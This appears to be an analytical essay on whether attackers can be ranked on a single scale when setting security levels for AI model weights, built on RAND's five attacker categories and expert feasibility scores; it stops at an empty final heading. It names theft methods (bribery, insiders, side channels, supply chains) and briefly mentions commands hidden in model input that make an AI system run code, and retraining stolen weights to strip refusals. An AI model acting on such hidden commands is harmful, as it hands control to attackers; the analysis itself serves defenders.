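# Whether attackers can be ranked on one scale when setting security levels for AI model weights

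## How security levels for model weights rank attackers

Security levels for artificial intelligence (AI) models are grades of protection against theft. A system at each level should withstand a corresponding class of attack, from amateur attempts up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, set out five levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, and later standards work builds on them.

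Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by running very large amounts of data through a network on thousands of specialised processors and adjusting the numbers to improve its outputs. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best models of its time, take up terabytes of storage. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's involvement.

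### Why attackers want weights, and why protection comes in grades

Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. According to estimates that RAND collected in 2024, training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure of the network before training begins, but RAND notes that an attacker might infer it from the weights.

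Theft also removes the developer's control. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's first author, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a developer's monitoring no longer matters once someone runs the model independently, and that further training can remove the refusals the developer trained in. Nevo accepted that a country seeking the best models for economic competition loses some of the benefit of a stolen model as newer ones appear, though it might still gain years on where it would otherwise have been. A better model released a few months later makes no difference to someone who wants to do one terrible thing that the stolen model makes possible.

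*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares weights with another kind of secret, the techniques developers use to build models. A stolen technique can be useful across several generations of models, but only to a thief with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Stolen weights can be used immediately. Weights are also easier to guard. An engineer can memorise an architecture but not terabytes of weights, and most people who use a model don't need to read the whole file.

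Few thefts of frontier model weights are publicly known. RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The best-known leak is that of Meta's Llama in 2023. Nevo gave it little weight as a security event because Meta was already giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it openly. The leak is therefore poor evidence of how secure a model would be if its developer meant to guard it.

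The main reason not to give every model the strongest protection is that the strictest measures slow research, limit how a company can deploy its products, and in some cases require new hardware. Not every model warrants such measures, and there is no reason to apply them to one whose developer has already published the weights. RAND did not say which models need which level, but it listed considerations for the decision, including whether a model's capabilities threaten national security and whether comparable capabilities are already available elsewhere. Partial protection is also useful. According to Nevo, no system is perfectly safe, but each added investment raises the resources an attacker needs and so reduces the number of organisations that could succeed.

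Cybersecurity has no settled view on fixed levels. General frameworks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, have moved away from them in recent years and leave each organisation to define its own requirements. RAND thought this reasonable where a company mainly bears its own losses, but a problem where a theft could harm the public, because without some common calibration companies can reach very different ideas of what counts as secure, and governments have no way to compare them. RAND also acknowledged a drawback of its choice to use fixed levels, since a predefined list can distract an organisation from its own weaknesses.

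### The five operational capacity categories

RAND first sorted attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money, infrastructure and access that go into them.

| Category and title | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand |
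| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no prior access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no prior access; the insider has far fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions, including human intelligence | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
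| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built over decades, plus the same state resources |

The figures are rough ceilings. For example, an operation belongs to OC2 if it is "roughly less capable than or comparable to" one skilled person working for several weeks with $10,000. The budget covers only what the attacker spends on that operation, not the cost of tools and networks built in earlier years. Budgets rise unevenly from one category to the next, by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100. RAND described the categories as thresholds along a continuum and did not claim that attackers fall into five distinct groups.

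The table's definitions describe operations rather than attackers, and one attacker can mount operations of several kinds. RAND wrote that each category's title is only "an intuitive example" of who might fall into it, and that the definition beneath the title overrides it. An experienced hacker who launches completely untargeted attacks is conducting an OC1 operation. A capable hacker group's operation counts as OC2 when the group attacks at random or treats the target as low priority, while the operations of many world-renowned criminal groups count as OC3. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it reserved OC5 for the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise most.

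So calling a particular state "an OC5 actor" is natural but imprecise, because its intelligence service might put OC4 effort into attacking one company and OC5 effort into attacking another in the same month. To apply the scale properly, a developer has to estimate who might want the weights and how much of their capacity they would commit to getting them. That commitment probably rises with the value of the model, so the same company could face a higher category next year even if no new attackers appear.

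RAND wrote that attackers "vary in funding, expertise, workforce size, preexisting organization access, and infrastructure", and that "we simplify these factors into a single scale." It then called the categories monotonic: "By definition, each category includes the capacities of all preceding ones." An OC4 operation can therefore do whatever an OC3 operation can do, and more. RAND stipulated this ordering rather than measuring it in real attackers, and it applies even to a category as mixed as OC3, which contains both criminal gangs and employees.

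The practical justification was that developers and policymakers want to match rising model capabilities with rising security requirements, and they need some notion of increasingly capable attackers to do so. RAND expected readers to correct for the simplification by picking the category that best fits the threat they have in mind and adjusting their defences where the attacker's abilities differ from those the category assumes.

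### From attack methods to security levels

RAND next listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine groups. They range from exploiting software that the victim has not updated, through stolen passwords and compromised suppliers, to bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. RAND included a method if there was evidence that attackers had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it judged it new but likely, or if several experts said attackers had used it in cases that remain secret.

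RAND then asked how feasible each method was for each category. It interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, people from the security industry and staff of frontier AI companies. The experts scored feasibility from 1 to 5, commented on draft scores, and debated them in workshops. A score of 1 meant up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point raised that range by 20 percentage points, so 5 meant more than 80 percent.

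Several assumptions sit behind those percentages:

- The victim is an average technology company with ordinary defences, unless the method is about beating a specific defence, in which case that defence is present.
- Success means real progress toward the weights. It need not mean getting hold of them.
- The estimate covers the attacker's willingness to use the method, given its cost and risk, as well as the ability to do so.
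- Where a category contains different kinds of attacker, the score belongs to whichever kind is best at that method.

The published scores are a rough consensus. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND described the results as a conceptual "center of mass" rather than an average. It discarded opinions that known cases contradicted. Experts agreed much more on OC1 to OC3 than on OC4 and OC5, which is unsurprising because outsiders see the strongest attackers' operations least.

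Finally, RAND turned the scores into security levels SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the operational capacity category of the same number. It placed the defences against a method in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Bribery, for example, scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5, so defences against bribed staff start at SL3, where RAND's lists first include an insider threat program. Exploiting flaws that already have a fix scored 3 even for OC1, so regular software updates belong to SL1. Side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from sources such as a machine's power use or stray emissions, first score above 1 at OC4, so protection against the simplest attacks that use stray emissions appears at SL4.

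Under the rule, ten of the 38 methods in RAND's table first require a defence at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4, and one, military takeover, at SL5. No method's score falls as the category rises.

A score of 1 covers any chance of success up to one in five for a single operation. RAND pointed out that many attempts raise the odds that one of them succeeds. If ten independent operations each have a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A method that the rule treats as out of reach for a category could therefore still matter if operations of that category are common, as amateur ones are.

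Besides applying this rule, RAND considered how measures interact and how many independent layers of defence a system needs, and it revised the lists through repeated consultation. Each level from SL2 upward requires all the controls of the levels below. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication. SL2 confines the weights to servers and brings in outside security reviews. At SL3, authorised staff can reach the weights only through a restricted software interface, and the system has two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and adds hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use.

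RAND makes a weaker claim for its highest security level than for the others. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that developing the missing measures might take about five years. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are therefore much more a matter of informed guesswork than the lower ones, and RAND offered all of its lists as benchmarks to adapt, not as a standard.

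Others have since started to write a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes the term "SL5" and its target from RAND's top level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which over 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies and national security leaders, are working on a technical roadmap to SL5. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted RAND's five categories unchanged and built a parallel set of levels for algorithmic secrets based on them. Several AI companies also define their security commitments by the attackers they aim to stop.

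All of these uses depend on real attackers being nested roughly as they are in the definitions. If they are, a developer can choose the strongest operation it needs to resist, build to the security level with the same number, and treat every weaker attacker as covered. But an attacker may have plenty of money and little skill, or little money and inside access, and a weak attacker may buy or steal what a strong one has made. The questions are therefore whether real attackers fit on one scale well enough for it to guide decisions about protecting model weights and, where they don't, whether the tiers are still more useful than the alternatives.

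## What it means to put attackers in order

Fitting attackers on one scale means ordering them, and an ordering can be more or less strict. In a strict ranking, one attacker in every pair ranks above the other. A looser ordering leaves some pairs unranked, though it may still be useful. RAND's categories OC1 to OC5 look like a strict ranking because they are numbered, but attackers themselves may or may not have such a ranking.

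### Ordering by one measure and by several

The category numbers form an ordinal scale, which shows which of two things ranks higher but not by how much. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the runner in second place may have lost by a second or by an hour. An ordinal scale allows comparisons but not arithmetic, so OC4 is not twice OC2, and a developer that faces one OC1 operation and one OC5 operation still faces OC5 rather than an average of OC3.

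Ranking attackers is easy if only one thing matters. If only money mattered, a list of budgets would settle every comparison. With several dimensions, each attacker has a capability profile, meaning its standing on each dimension separately. One attacker dominates another if it is at least as strong on every dimension and stronger on at least one. Four invented attackers show how this can fail to produce a ranking:

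| Attacker | Money for the operation | Security skill | Access to the developer's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | $500 | Low | None |
| Criminal group | $500,000 | High | None |
| Employee in debt | $500 | Low | Login to the servers that hold the weights |
| Intelligence service | $8 million | Very high | The same login, through a recruited employee |

The intelligence service dominates the other three attackers, and the criminal group and the employee both dominate the amateur. But the criminal group has more money and skill than the employee, and the employee has access that the group lacks, so neither dominates the other. An ordering that leaves some pairs unranked is a partial order. Ranking these two would require deciding how to weigh the employee's access against the group's money and skill.

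Nested tiers, in which each tier includes all the capabilities of the tiers below it, avoid the problem by covering both the group and the employee without ranking one against the other. The lowest tier that covers both combines the group's money and skill with the employee's login, so it describes an attacker stronger than either.

RAND does something similar with OC3, which contains both crime syndicates and insiders. It acknowledges that the measures needed against the two overlap only in part, but puts both sets of measures into SL3 because robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment. The insider's place on the scale therefore depends more on the defender's spending than on the insider's abilities. This is a reasonable way to build a list of controls, and the two attackers can also combine, since a criminal group can bribe an employee. But being in the same category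 doesn't make them equally strong in any sense that would let a developer treat them as interchangeable.

### How often two attackers are comparable

Gaps in an ordering, where neither of two attackers ranks above the other, matter little if they are rare. They become rarer as the dimensions become more closely correlated, and a simple probability calculation shows by how much.

RAND's five factors are funding, expertise, workforce size, existing access to the target organisation, and infrastructure. Assume that these are independent, so that knowing an attacker's budget would not help predict its skill, and that exact ties never happen. Of two attackers picked at random, one has more money. To dominate the other, it must also be ahead on the remaining four factors, and its chance on each is one half. The probability that the two are comparable is therefore (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. With d independent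 dimensions it is 2^(1−d), which gives 1 in 2 for two dimensions, 1 in 4 for three and 1 in 512 for ten.

Mathematicians study the same question with points scattered at random in a cube. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) gives the chance that one given point lies below another on every coordinate as 2^(−d). Either point may be the lower one, so doubling this gives the result above. Ilienko and Jin also note that the shape of each distribution doesn't matter as long as the coordinates are independent and continuous, because only the order of values on each coordinate counts. The result therefore holds even if a few attackers have enormous budgets and most have tiny ones.

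Among ten random attackers rated on five independent dimensions, fewer than three of the 45 pairs would be comparable on average. About eight of the ten would have nobody above them, so most of the group would be tied for "strongest". Three random attackers would form a complete ranking only once in 1,296 draws on average, because each of the other four dimensions would have to put them in the same order as money does, out of six possible orders.

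In practice, an attacker that is strong on one dimension tends to be strong on the others, because money pays for skilled staff and more staff can build more infrastructure. This correlation makes attackers easier to rank. To estimate the effect, suppose that an attacker's standing on each dimension is the sum of its overall resources, which are common to all dimensions, and a part specific to that dimension. If these parts are independent, equally variable and follow bell curves, any two dimensions have a correlation of 0.5.

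The attacker with more overall resources dominates the other if none of the five specific differences between them is unfavourable enough to cancel that lead. The overall difference and the five specific differences are six random quantities with the same distribution, so each attacker dominates the other with probability 1 in 6, and the chance that the pair is comparable is one third. With d dimensions the chance is 2/(d+1), which falls far more slowly than the 2^(1−d) for independent dimensions. For five dimensions, a correlation of 0.8 raises the chance to about 58 percent, and 0.9 raises it to about 70 percent.

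These correlations are illustrative, not measured, but they cover the range of possibilities. A single scale would be nearly useless for comparing individual attackers if the five factors in capability were unrelated. If the factors mostly rise and fall together, the scale works for most pairs of attackers but still fails for a substantial minority. Prior access fits this pattern worst, since an employee with no budget may have more of it than a well-funded gang.

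The calculation also makes the problem look worse than it is in two ways. First, even a trivial shortfall on one dimension rules out dominance. An attacker with a hundred times the money and one fewer member of staff does not dominate its rival, although any defence planner would consider it more dangerous. Second, the number of dimensions is partly a matter of choice. Splitting expertise into software, hardware and human intelligence would lower the figure without any change in the attackers. The 1 in 16 figure is therefore more useful as a warning about the assumption behind a single number than as an estimate of how often that assumption fails.

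### Three claims behind one label

Someone who says that SL3 will protect a company from criminal gangs is usually relying on three claims at once.

Putting attackers in order can mean that the tiers are nested by definition. If OC4 means "everything in OC3 and more", then an operation that lacks some OC3 capability is not an OC4 operation, however large the agency behind it. No evidence can therefore refute the nesting.

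Ranking attackers also assumes that real attackers fit the tier a developer assigns them to. This is a factual claim, and it can be wrong in both directions. A gang assigned to OC3 may have a capability that belongs to OC4, in which case SL3 may not stop it. An intelligence agency assigned to OC4 may be unable to do what a well-placed employee does every day.

The last assumption is that an attacker stays in its tier over time. This matters because developers choose a security level now and rely on it for years. RAND cautioned that its estimates describe current feasibility, and it marked seven of its 38 attack methods as ones whose nature could change very rapidly. The seven are social engineering (tricking staff into helping), password cracking, and all five methods specific to AI systems, such as commands hidden in a model's input that make the system run code.

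Confusing these claims makes the debate harder to follow. A defender of the tiers might respond to a case of a surprisingly capable gang by pointing out that the definitions still nest, which is true but doesn't address whether the gang was assigned to the right tier. Similarly, a critic who shows that gangs have become more capable over ten years has shown that assignments go out of date, but not that any assignment was wrong when it was made.

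### The case against relying on the label

The critic's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Capability has several dimensions, so one number leaves out some of what decides whether an attack succeeds.
2. Means pass between attackers, so an attacker may hold tools or access that it could never have produced itself.
3. Attackers take the cheapest route that works, so the outcome depends on the weakest point within their reach more than on their overall strength.
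4. Therefore, an attacker's label does not say what a security level will stop.

The first premise is hardly disputed, since RAND described its own scale as a simplification of several factors. The premise's importance depends on the correlations above.

The second is true at least to the extent that attackers trade with one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in their later study of algorithmic secrets, give market prices of between $10,000 and $2.5 million for a single zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not know about or has not fixed. The cheapest would use up the whole budget of an OC2 operation. The most expensive would cost two and a half times the OC3 ceiling but only a quarter of the OC4 ceiling.

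A market like this partly supports the scale, because attackers with more money can buy more capability, which brings their rankings on different dimensions closer together. Theft, leaks and gifts weaken the scale when they transfer capability for much less than it cost to make. The critic therefore has to show that capability reaches attackers who could not otherwise have afforded it, not only that it passes between attackers.

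RAND's own account of defence supports the third premise. Different kinds of attack can each offer a separate route to the weights, and extra spending against one does not make up for a gap in another. A company with excellent network security can still have its weights stolen through a forgotten, badly protected copy. Defences have profiles just as attackers do, and two companies with different weaknesses may be as hard to rank as the criminal group and the employee.

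Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a label does not guarantee what a level will stop. To show that the label is uninformative, the critic would have to establish that exceptions are common or concentrated in the cases that matter most. A label that was right nine times in ten would still be useful, though perhaps not for a model whose theft could cause a catastrophe.

The main reply to this argument is that RAND ranks operations rather than attackers, and each category sets an upper limit on what an operation has available. If so, the premises do little damage to the scale. An operation with uneven capabilities fits in any category whose limits are high enough on every dimension. A gang that acquires a better exploit (code that turns a software flaw into access) is now running a more capable operation, which belongs in a higher category. And an attacker looking for an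 easy way in should find few, because the matching security level includes defences against every method the experts thought feasible for that category.

This is a good defence of the scale, but it makes the developer's job harder. The developer has to judge how much effort an enemy would commit and also forecast what that enemy might buy, steal or receive before attacking. A company that builds SL3 because it worries about cybercrime syndicates and sees them named in the title of OC3 is relying on the label instead of making that forecast.

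The definitions also don't specify whether an operation's resources or its capabilities determine its category. RAND classifies operations by their "resources and capabilities", which usually match, but someone with a few days and $1,000 can download an exploit that took a skilled team months to write. If resources determine the category, this is an OC1 operation, and the experts' estimates of what OC1 can do are too low. If capabilities determine it, the operation belongs in a higher category and the estimates can still be correct, but the developer learns the category only when it sees the attack. Either way, the developer may end up with too little protection.

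The critic and the defender can both accept that the categories nest and that attackers' profiles are uneven. They disagree about how often cheap operations acquire expensive capabilities, and whether a developer can anticipate this well enough to choose a security level.

### When a scale is ordinal enough

No scale will rank every pair of attackers correctly. A more useful standard is whether a scale orders them well enough for the decisions that depend on it, and three tests determine this.

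Tiers are nested if operations assigned to a higher tier can do what operations assigned to a lower tier can do, at least for the methods that lead to the weights. Two attackers within one tier need not be comparable, provided that the tier's defences cover both. Nesting fails if a developer protected against the standard operations of states is still open to something that an ordinary criminal or a junior employee can do.

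A ranking is stable enough if attackers stay in their assigned tiers for as long as the decisions based on it last. If attackers change tier every two years, a yearly password review can adjust, but a project to build a new kind of data centre cannot. RAND estimates that the measures missing from the top level will take five years to develop, so whoever builds that level has to plan for the attackers of the following decade.

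For a developer, the most important test of a scale is whether it rarely leads to under-protection. This happens when a developer picks a security level to stop a particular kind of attacker, meets that level, and still loses the weights because the attacker was more capable than its tier implied. Placing an attacker too high wastes money and slows research, but the developer can correct that error later, whereas the theft of weights can't be undone. A scale could therefore contain many mistakes and still be safe to use if most of them were overestimates of attackers' capabilities.

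What rate is low enough depends on the model, and there is no agreed figure. It would be sensible to compare the tiers with whatever a developer would otherwise use, which may be just its own judgement.

A developer could follow the scheme correctly and still be under-protected because of where the scale places insiders. RAND warns that the SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, "which are one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". A developer might choose SL2 because its model isn't valuable enough to attract organised crime, but its own staff are there regardless, and the defences against them start only at SL3. The scale puts insiders above professional hackers because they cost more to defend against, but readers could easily take this to mean that insiders become a threat later.

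### What the experts' scores reveal about nesting

The nearest thing to a direct test of nesting is RAND's table of expert scores for the 38 attack methods. The scores, from 1 (unlikely to succeed) to 5 (likely to succeed), never fall from one category to the next, but the size of the steps varies a great deal:

| Step | Methods with a higher score | Methods with the same score | Methods with a lower score |
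|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 to OC2 | 9 | 29 | 0 |
| OC2 to OC3 | 28 | 10 | 0 |
| OC3 to OC4 | 24 | 14 | 0 |
| OC4 to OC5 | 24 | 14 | 0 |

The largest gap is between lone professionals and organised or inside attackers. Amateurs and lone professionals look much alike because 23 of the 29 unchanged scores in the first row are for methods that are infeasible for both.

The boundary between OC3 and OC4 gets the most attention because it roughly separates criminals from states. In its text, RAND counts eight methods that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The score table has nine such rows. The difference is probably military takeover, which scores 2 for OC5 and 1 for everyone else. The other eight are:

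- deliberate backdoors in access control systems
- model extraction
- side-channel attacks
- evading physical access controls
- breaking into protected hardware
- armed break-in
- placing a recruit inside the company
- using leverage over the organisation as a whole

The remaining 29 methods are all at least somewhat feasible for OC3. Ten score 2 for that category, six score 3, eleven score 4 and two score 5. On 13 of the 29, including social engineering, bribery, extortion and direct physical access to sensitive systems, a standard operation by a leading state scores no higher than a crime syndicate or an insider. On the other 16 the state scores higher, usually by one point and sometimes by two, as with large stocks of zero-days, wiretaps, and finding less secure copies of the data.

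A one-point gap on a single method matters more than it appears to because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, real campaigns typically chain several methods together. An attacker with a 50 percent chance at each of three independent steps completes the whole chain 12.5 percent of the time, while one with a 70 percent chance at each step completes it about 34 percent of the time. An attacker that is at least as good at every step is also at least as good at every chain of independent steps, so nesting on single methods carries over to whole operations. However, the scores do not cover skill at combining methods, which RAND treated as a separate capability outside this part of its analysis.

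The table is weaker evidence for nesting than it appears, mainly because the experts scored the best actor in each category. OC4 by definition includes every capacity of OC3, so its best actor must do at least as well as the best in OC3, and a falling score would contradict the definitions. The table therefore confirms that the experts applied the scheme consistently. It shows much less about whether a particular intelligence service can do everything that a particular gang or employee can do.

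Scoring only the best actor also makes each column a composite. OC3 scores 4 for finding and exploiting individual zero-days and 5 for turning limited access into wider access. The first score may reflect an experienced criminal team and the second a member of staff, but few real attackers would match the whole column. This errs on the safe side when setting defences, but it hides the pairs of attackers most likely to show that attackers don't nest. A better test of nesting would score insiders and syndicates in separate columns and check whether either ever beats OC4.

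Each score covers a single operation, so attackers in a category that scores lower on every method could still commit more thefts if they ran far more operations.

How much the experts disagreed depended on the attack method as well as the attacker category. RAND reports that opinions varied little on ordinary digital attacks but widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual routes into networks. Of the nine methods that separate OC1 to OC3 from the categories above, seven fall into these disputed groups. Another, model extraction, is in the AI-specific group, where the experts mostly agreed that nobody could be sure. Only backdoors in access control systems are in a group where opinions were close. The experts had little doubt that states are stronger than criminals, but the list of methods that supposedly only states can use is based mostly on their least settled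 judgements.

A second round of expert scoring gives some idea of how widely such judgements apply. For the 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten remotely. The experts assessed 44 methods of acquiring algorithmic secrets, 38 from the earlier work and six new. They judged several methods feasible at every capability level, including OC1, among them exposed credentials, badly configured systems, social engineering, former employees and compromises of the software supply chain. According to the study, such methods succeed mainly because of the defender's human and process failures, and need little technical sophistication.

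Some of this matches the earlier scores, in which amateurs already had a 40 to 60 percent chance of succeeding with exposed credentials and social engineering. The supply chain scores changed, however. In 2024, RAND's experts gave OC1 a score of 1 and OC2 a score of 2 for compromising outside code that a company builds into its own software. By 2026, software supply chain methods scored highly across all five attacker categories, and only hardware supply chains remained substantially harder for OC1 and OC2.

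The rise in amateurs' scores is too large to ignore, but it can't be counted as a measured trend in their capability because the two studies differ in several ways. The 2026 experts were considering secrets spread across laptops, documents and conversations, which are harder to guard than weights. They also gave yes-or-no answers on feasibility, which the researchers aggregated and converted to a five-point scale. A high score in 2026 may therefore reflect how many experts thought a method was possible, whereas a high score in 2024 meant that one operation would probably succeed.

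Methods that are feasible for everyone do not break the nesting of the tiers, because their scores do not fall as attackers become more capable. They do make the tiers less informative. If an amateur and an intelligence service can both use a password that an engineer left in public code, knowing which of them is coming does not help the developer decide whether to remove it. The category of attacker starts to matter once the defender has closed the openings that anyone can use, so differences between attackers should count for more at the higher security levels. The scores are least helpful at those levels, because they mostly assume a victim with only SL1 defences. Against a well-defended company, the gaps between attackers could be larger than the table implies, or the order could be different.

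Experts also disagree about what they are defending against at that end of the scale. In the 2026 study, some participants from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protections, such as soundproofing and shielding against stray emissions, were necessary or worth the cost. Most participants from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. Intelligence veterans may know of operations that the others have never seen, or they may be carrying over habits from agencies whose secrets are unlike a company's. Where the top tiers belong depends partly on which explanation is true, and adding up the scores cannot show which one is.

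## The separate dimensions of attacker capability

Experts may disagree about the strongest attackers partly because they have different strengths in mind. RAND combined funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure in one scale. Legal cover, tolerance for being caught, patience and the means to run a stolen model also affect whether someone can steal weights and gain from the theft. Whether attackers can be ranked in a single order depends heavily on which of these nine dimensions a scale includes.

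### Nine dimensions and how they differ

An attacker's money is what it can spend on the operation, while its infrastructure is what it already has, such as servers, hacking tools and a stock of exploits. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project on the misuse of openly released AI models, similarly distinguishes what an attacker controls now from what it could acquire. The distinction matters most for states. RAND notes that analysts often estimate the cost of an attack as if the attacker were starting from scratch, for example $500,000 for an exploit against the Chrome browser, but a state that has already built the exploit pays far less to use it again.

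Budget estimates also depend on whether they cover one operation or a whole campaign. Zhang puts the campaigns of Conti, a ransomware group, in a $1 million to $10 million budget band, above RAND's $1 million ceiling for crime syndicates. But RAND's ceiling applies to one operation and a campaign can include many, so Conti could fit both.

Expertise determines which methods an attacker can attempt, while staff and time determine how many it can carry out. Ten ordinary hackers may miss a flaw that one specialist would find. Organisation matters as well as headcount. In Zhang's taxonomy, a group of four to twelve people with an informal leader is near the bottom, and an institution of a hundred or more that keeps its knowledge when individuals leave is at the top.

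Patience is the calendar time an attacker will wait for a result. It is separate from staff time, since someone who copies a few files a week for a year needs plenty of patience but hardly any labour. Zhang cites figures from the security firm Mandiant, which found that intruders in 2025 had spent a median of 14 days inside victims' systems before detection, and that about 12 percent had been there for more than six months. Zhang treats these figures as a rough proxy for patience, since they reflect how quickly victims notice as well as how long attackers would have stayed.

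Prior access is a position inside a particular target, such as a login, a badge or a seat on the research team. Unlike infrastructure, which an attacker can use against many victims, it works only against the organisation that granted it. Zhang counts an insider position as infrastructure, in the same tier as use of a university laboratory. That is reasonable for a study of openly released models, where there is no company to break into. For weight theft, it would hide the most important fact about an employee, which is that they already have access to the target. Prior access is also the dimension the developer controls most directly, because the developer decides who has access to what.

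Legal cover is the protection and powers a government gives its operators, such as freedom from prosecution at home and the ability to intercept communications. RAND warns that weights will be significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. Tolerance for being caught is how much exposure an attacker will accept. An intelligence officer with full legal cover may avoid a noisy method because it would reveal a source or provoke another government, while a teenager with no cover may not care. RAND's feasibility scores account for willingness to take risks, but its category definitions do not include it.

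The means to use stolen weights, chiefly computing power, matter after the theft. A thief without them could still publish or sell the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar point about stolen techniques, which a poorly equipped thief might pass to a better-resourced actor. An attacker's ability to use the weights is a better guide to their motive and the likely damage than to the chance of a successful break-in.

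### Capability, intent and priority

An attacker's capability is what it could do, its intent is whether it wants these particular weights, and its priority is how much of its capability it would commit to getting them. RAND's categories describe what an attacker puts into an operation, so they combine capability with priority and leave the developer to judge intent.

RAND's figures give some idea of how much priority matters. The ceiling is $10 million for an OC4 operation and $1 billion for an OC5 operation, so 100 OC4 operations at the ceiling would cost as much as one OC5 operation at its ceiling. A state that runs 100 standard operations a year might therefore have the money for one top-priority operation, but only by giving up much else. RAND reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to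 cyber operations in 2020. A $1 billion operation would be more than a quarter of that $3.7 billion. Even a much poorer state can easily fund ordinary operations. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends between $400 million and $800 million on its cyber operations.

An attacker's patience and tolerance for being caught depend partly on its priorities. A cautious intelligence service can decide to accept an embarrassing exposure to steal one model. Priorities alone don't give an attacker access, so a criminal gang without a login would still have to get one, though it can try to buy it.

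### How earlier schemes combined the dimensions

Rating attackers means choosing between a detailed profile, which may not rank them, and a single rating, which ranks them by discarding information.

Evaluators using the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, give an attack points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment it requires, then add the points to get its attack potential. A high score on one factor can therefore make up for a low score on another. Suppose that, on an invented scale, one attack scores 8 for confidential knowledge and 0 for expertise, while another scores 5 for expertise and 3 for time. Both total 8, but the developer would stop the first by restricting documents and the second by fixing a software flaw. The total is useful for certifying a product, which depends on how hard the product is to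 break, but a developer can't use it to work out what kind of attacker to expect.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, sorted attackers into six tiers in its 2013 report on resilient military systems, based mainly on what they can do with vulnerabilities. Those at the bottom use known flaws, those in the middle discover new ones, and the states at the top can create flaws, for instance by tampering with products before delivery. This gives a clear ranking, but an employee with a valid login doesn't need a vulnerability and so has no obvious place in it.

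STIX, a standard format for sharing information about cyber threats, describes an attacker's type, role, and sophistication separately. RAND cites it for descriptions of some of its own five factors. According to Zhang, STIX has twelve terms for type, seven for role, and seven levels of sophistication, from "none" to "strategic". Zhang adds that these are mainly labels for sharing intelligence, not a graded scale for analysis. An analyst who passes on only the sophistication level leaves out the type of attacker.

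In 2007 Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, published a generic threat matrix that comes closer to a full profile of an attacker. It rates commitment, including stealth and the time the attacker will invest, separately from resources such as technical staff, knowledge and access. But each row of the matrix is a fixed combination of ratings with a numbered threat level, so an analyst has to assign an attacker with an unusual profile to the nearest row.

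Zhang goes furthest in keeping the dimensions separate. The taxonomy has six: technical sophistication with AI models, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, finance and time horizon. Each has four or five tiers, and Zhang insists that no single attribute should decide the overall risk. Two worked examples illustrate the approach:

| Dimension | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
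|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 2 | 3 |
| Prior domain knowledge | 3 | 2 |
| Organisational capacity | 1 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 3 |
| Finance | 1 | 3 |
| Time horizon | 4 | 2 |

Neither attacker dominates the other, because the researcher leads on knowledge and time and the group leads on everything else. Adding the tiers would give 13 for the researcher and 15 for the group, but this ranking depends on treating a step in finance as equal to a step in knowledge. Zhang argues that calling both attackers "moderately capable" would hide differences that should change how developers test for them.

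Six attributes with these tiers allow 12,500 profiles. No developer could write a security plan for each, so someone eventually has to group them. Zhang also has no attribute for legal cover or tolerance for being caught, and the two profiles are invented examples, not measurements of real attackers.

### Five attackers compared

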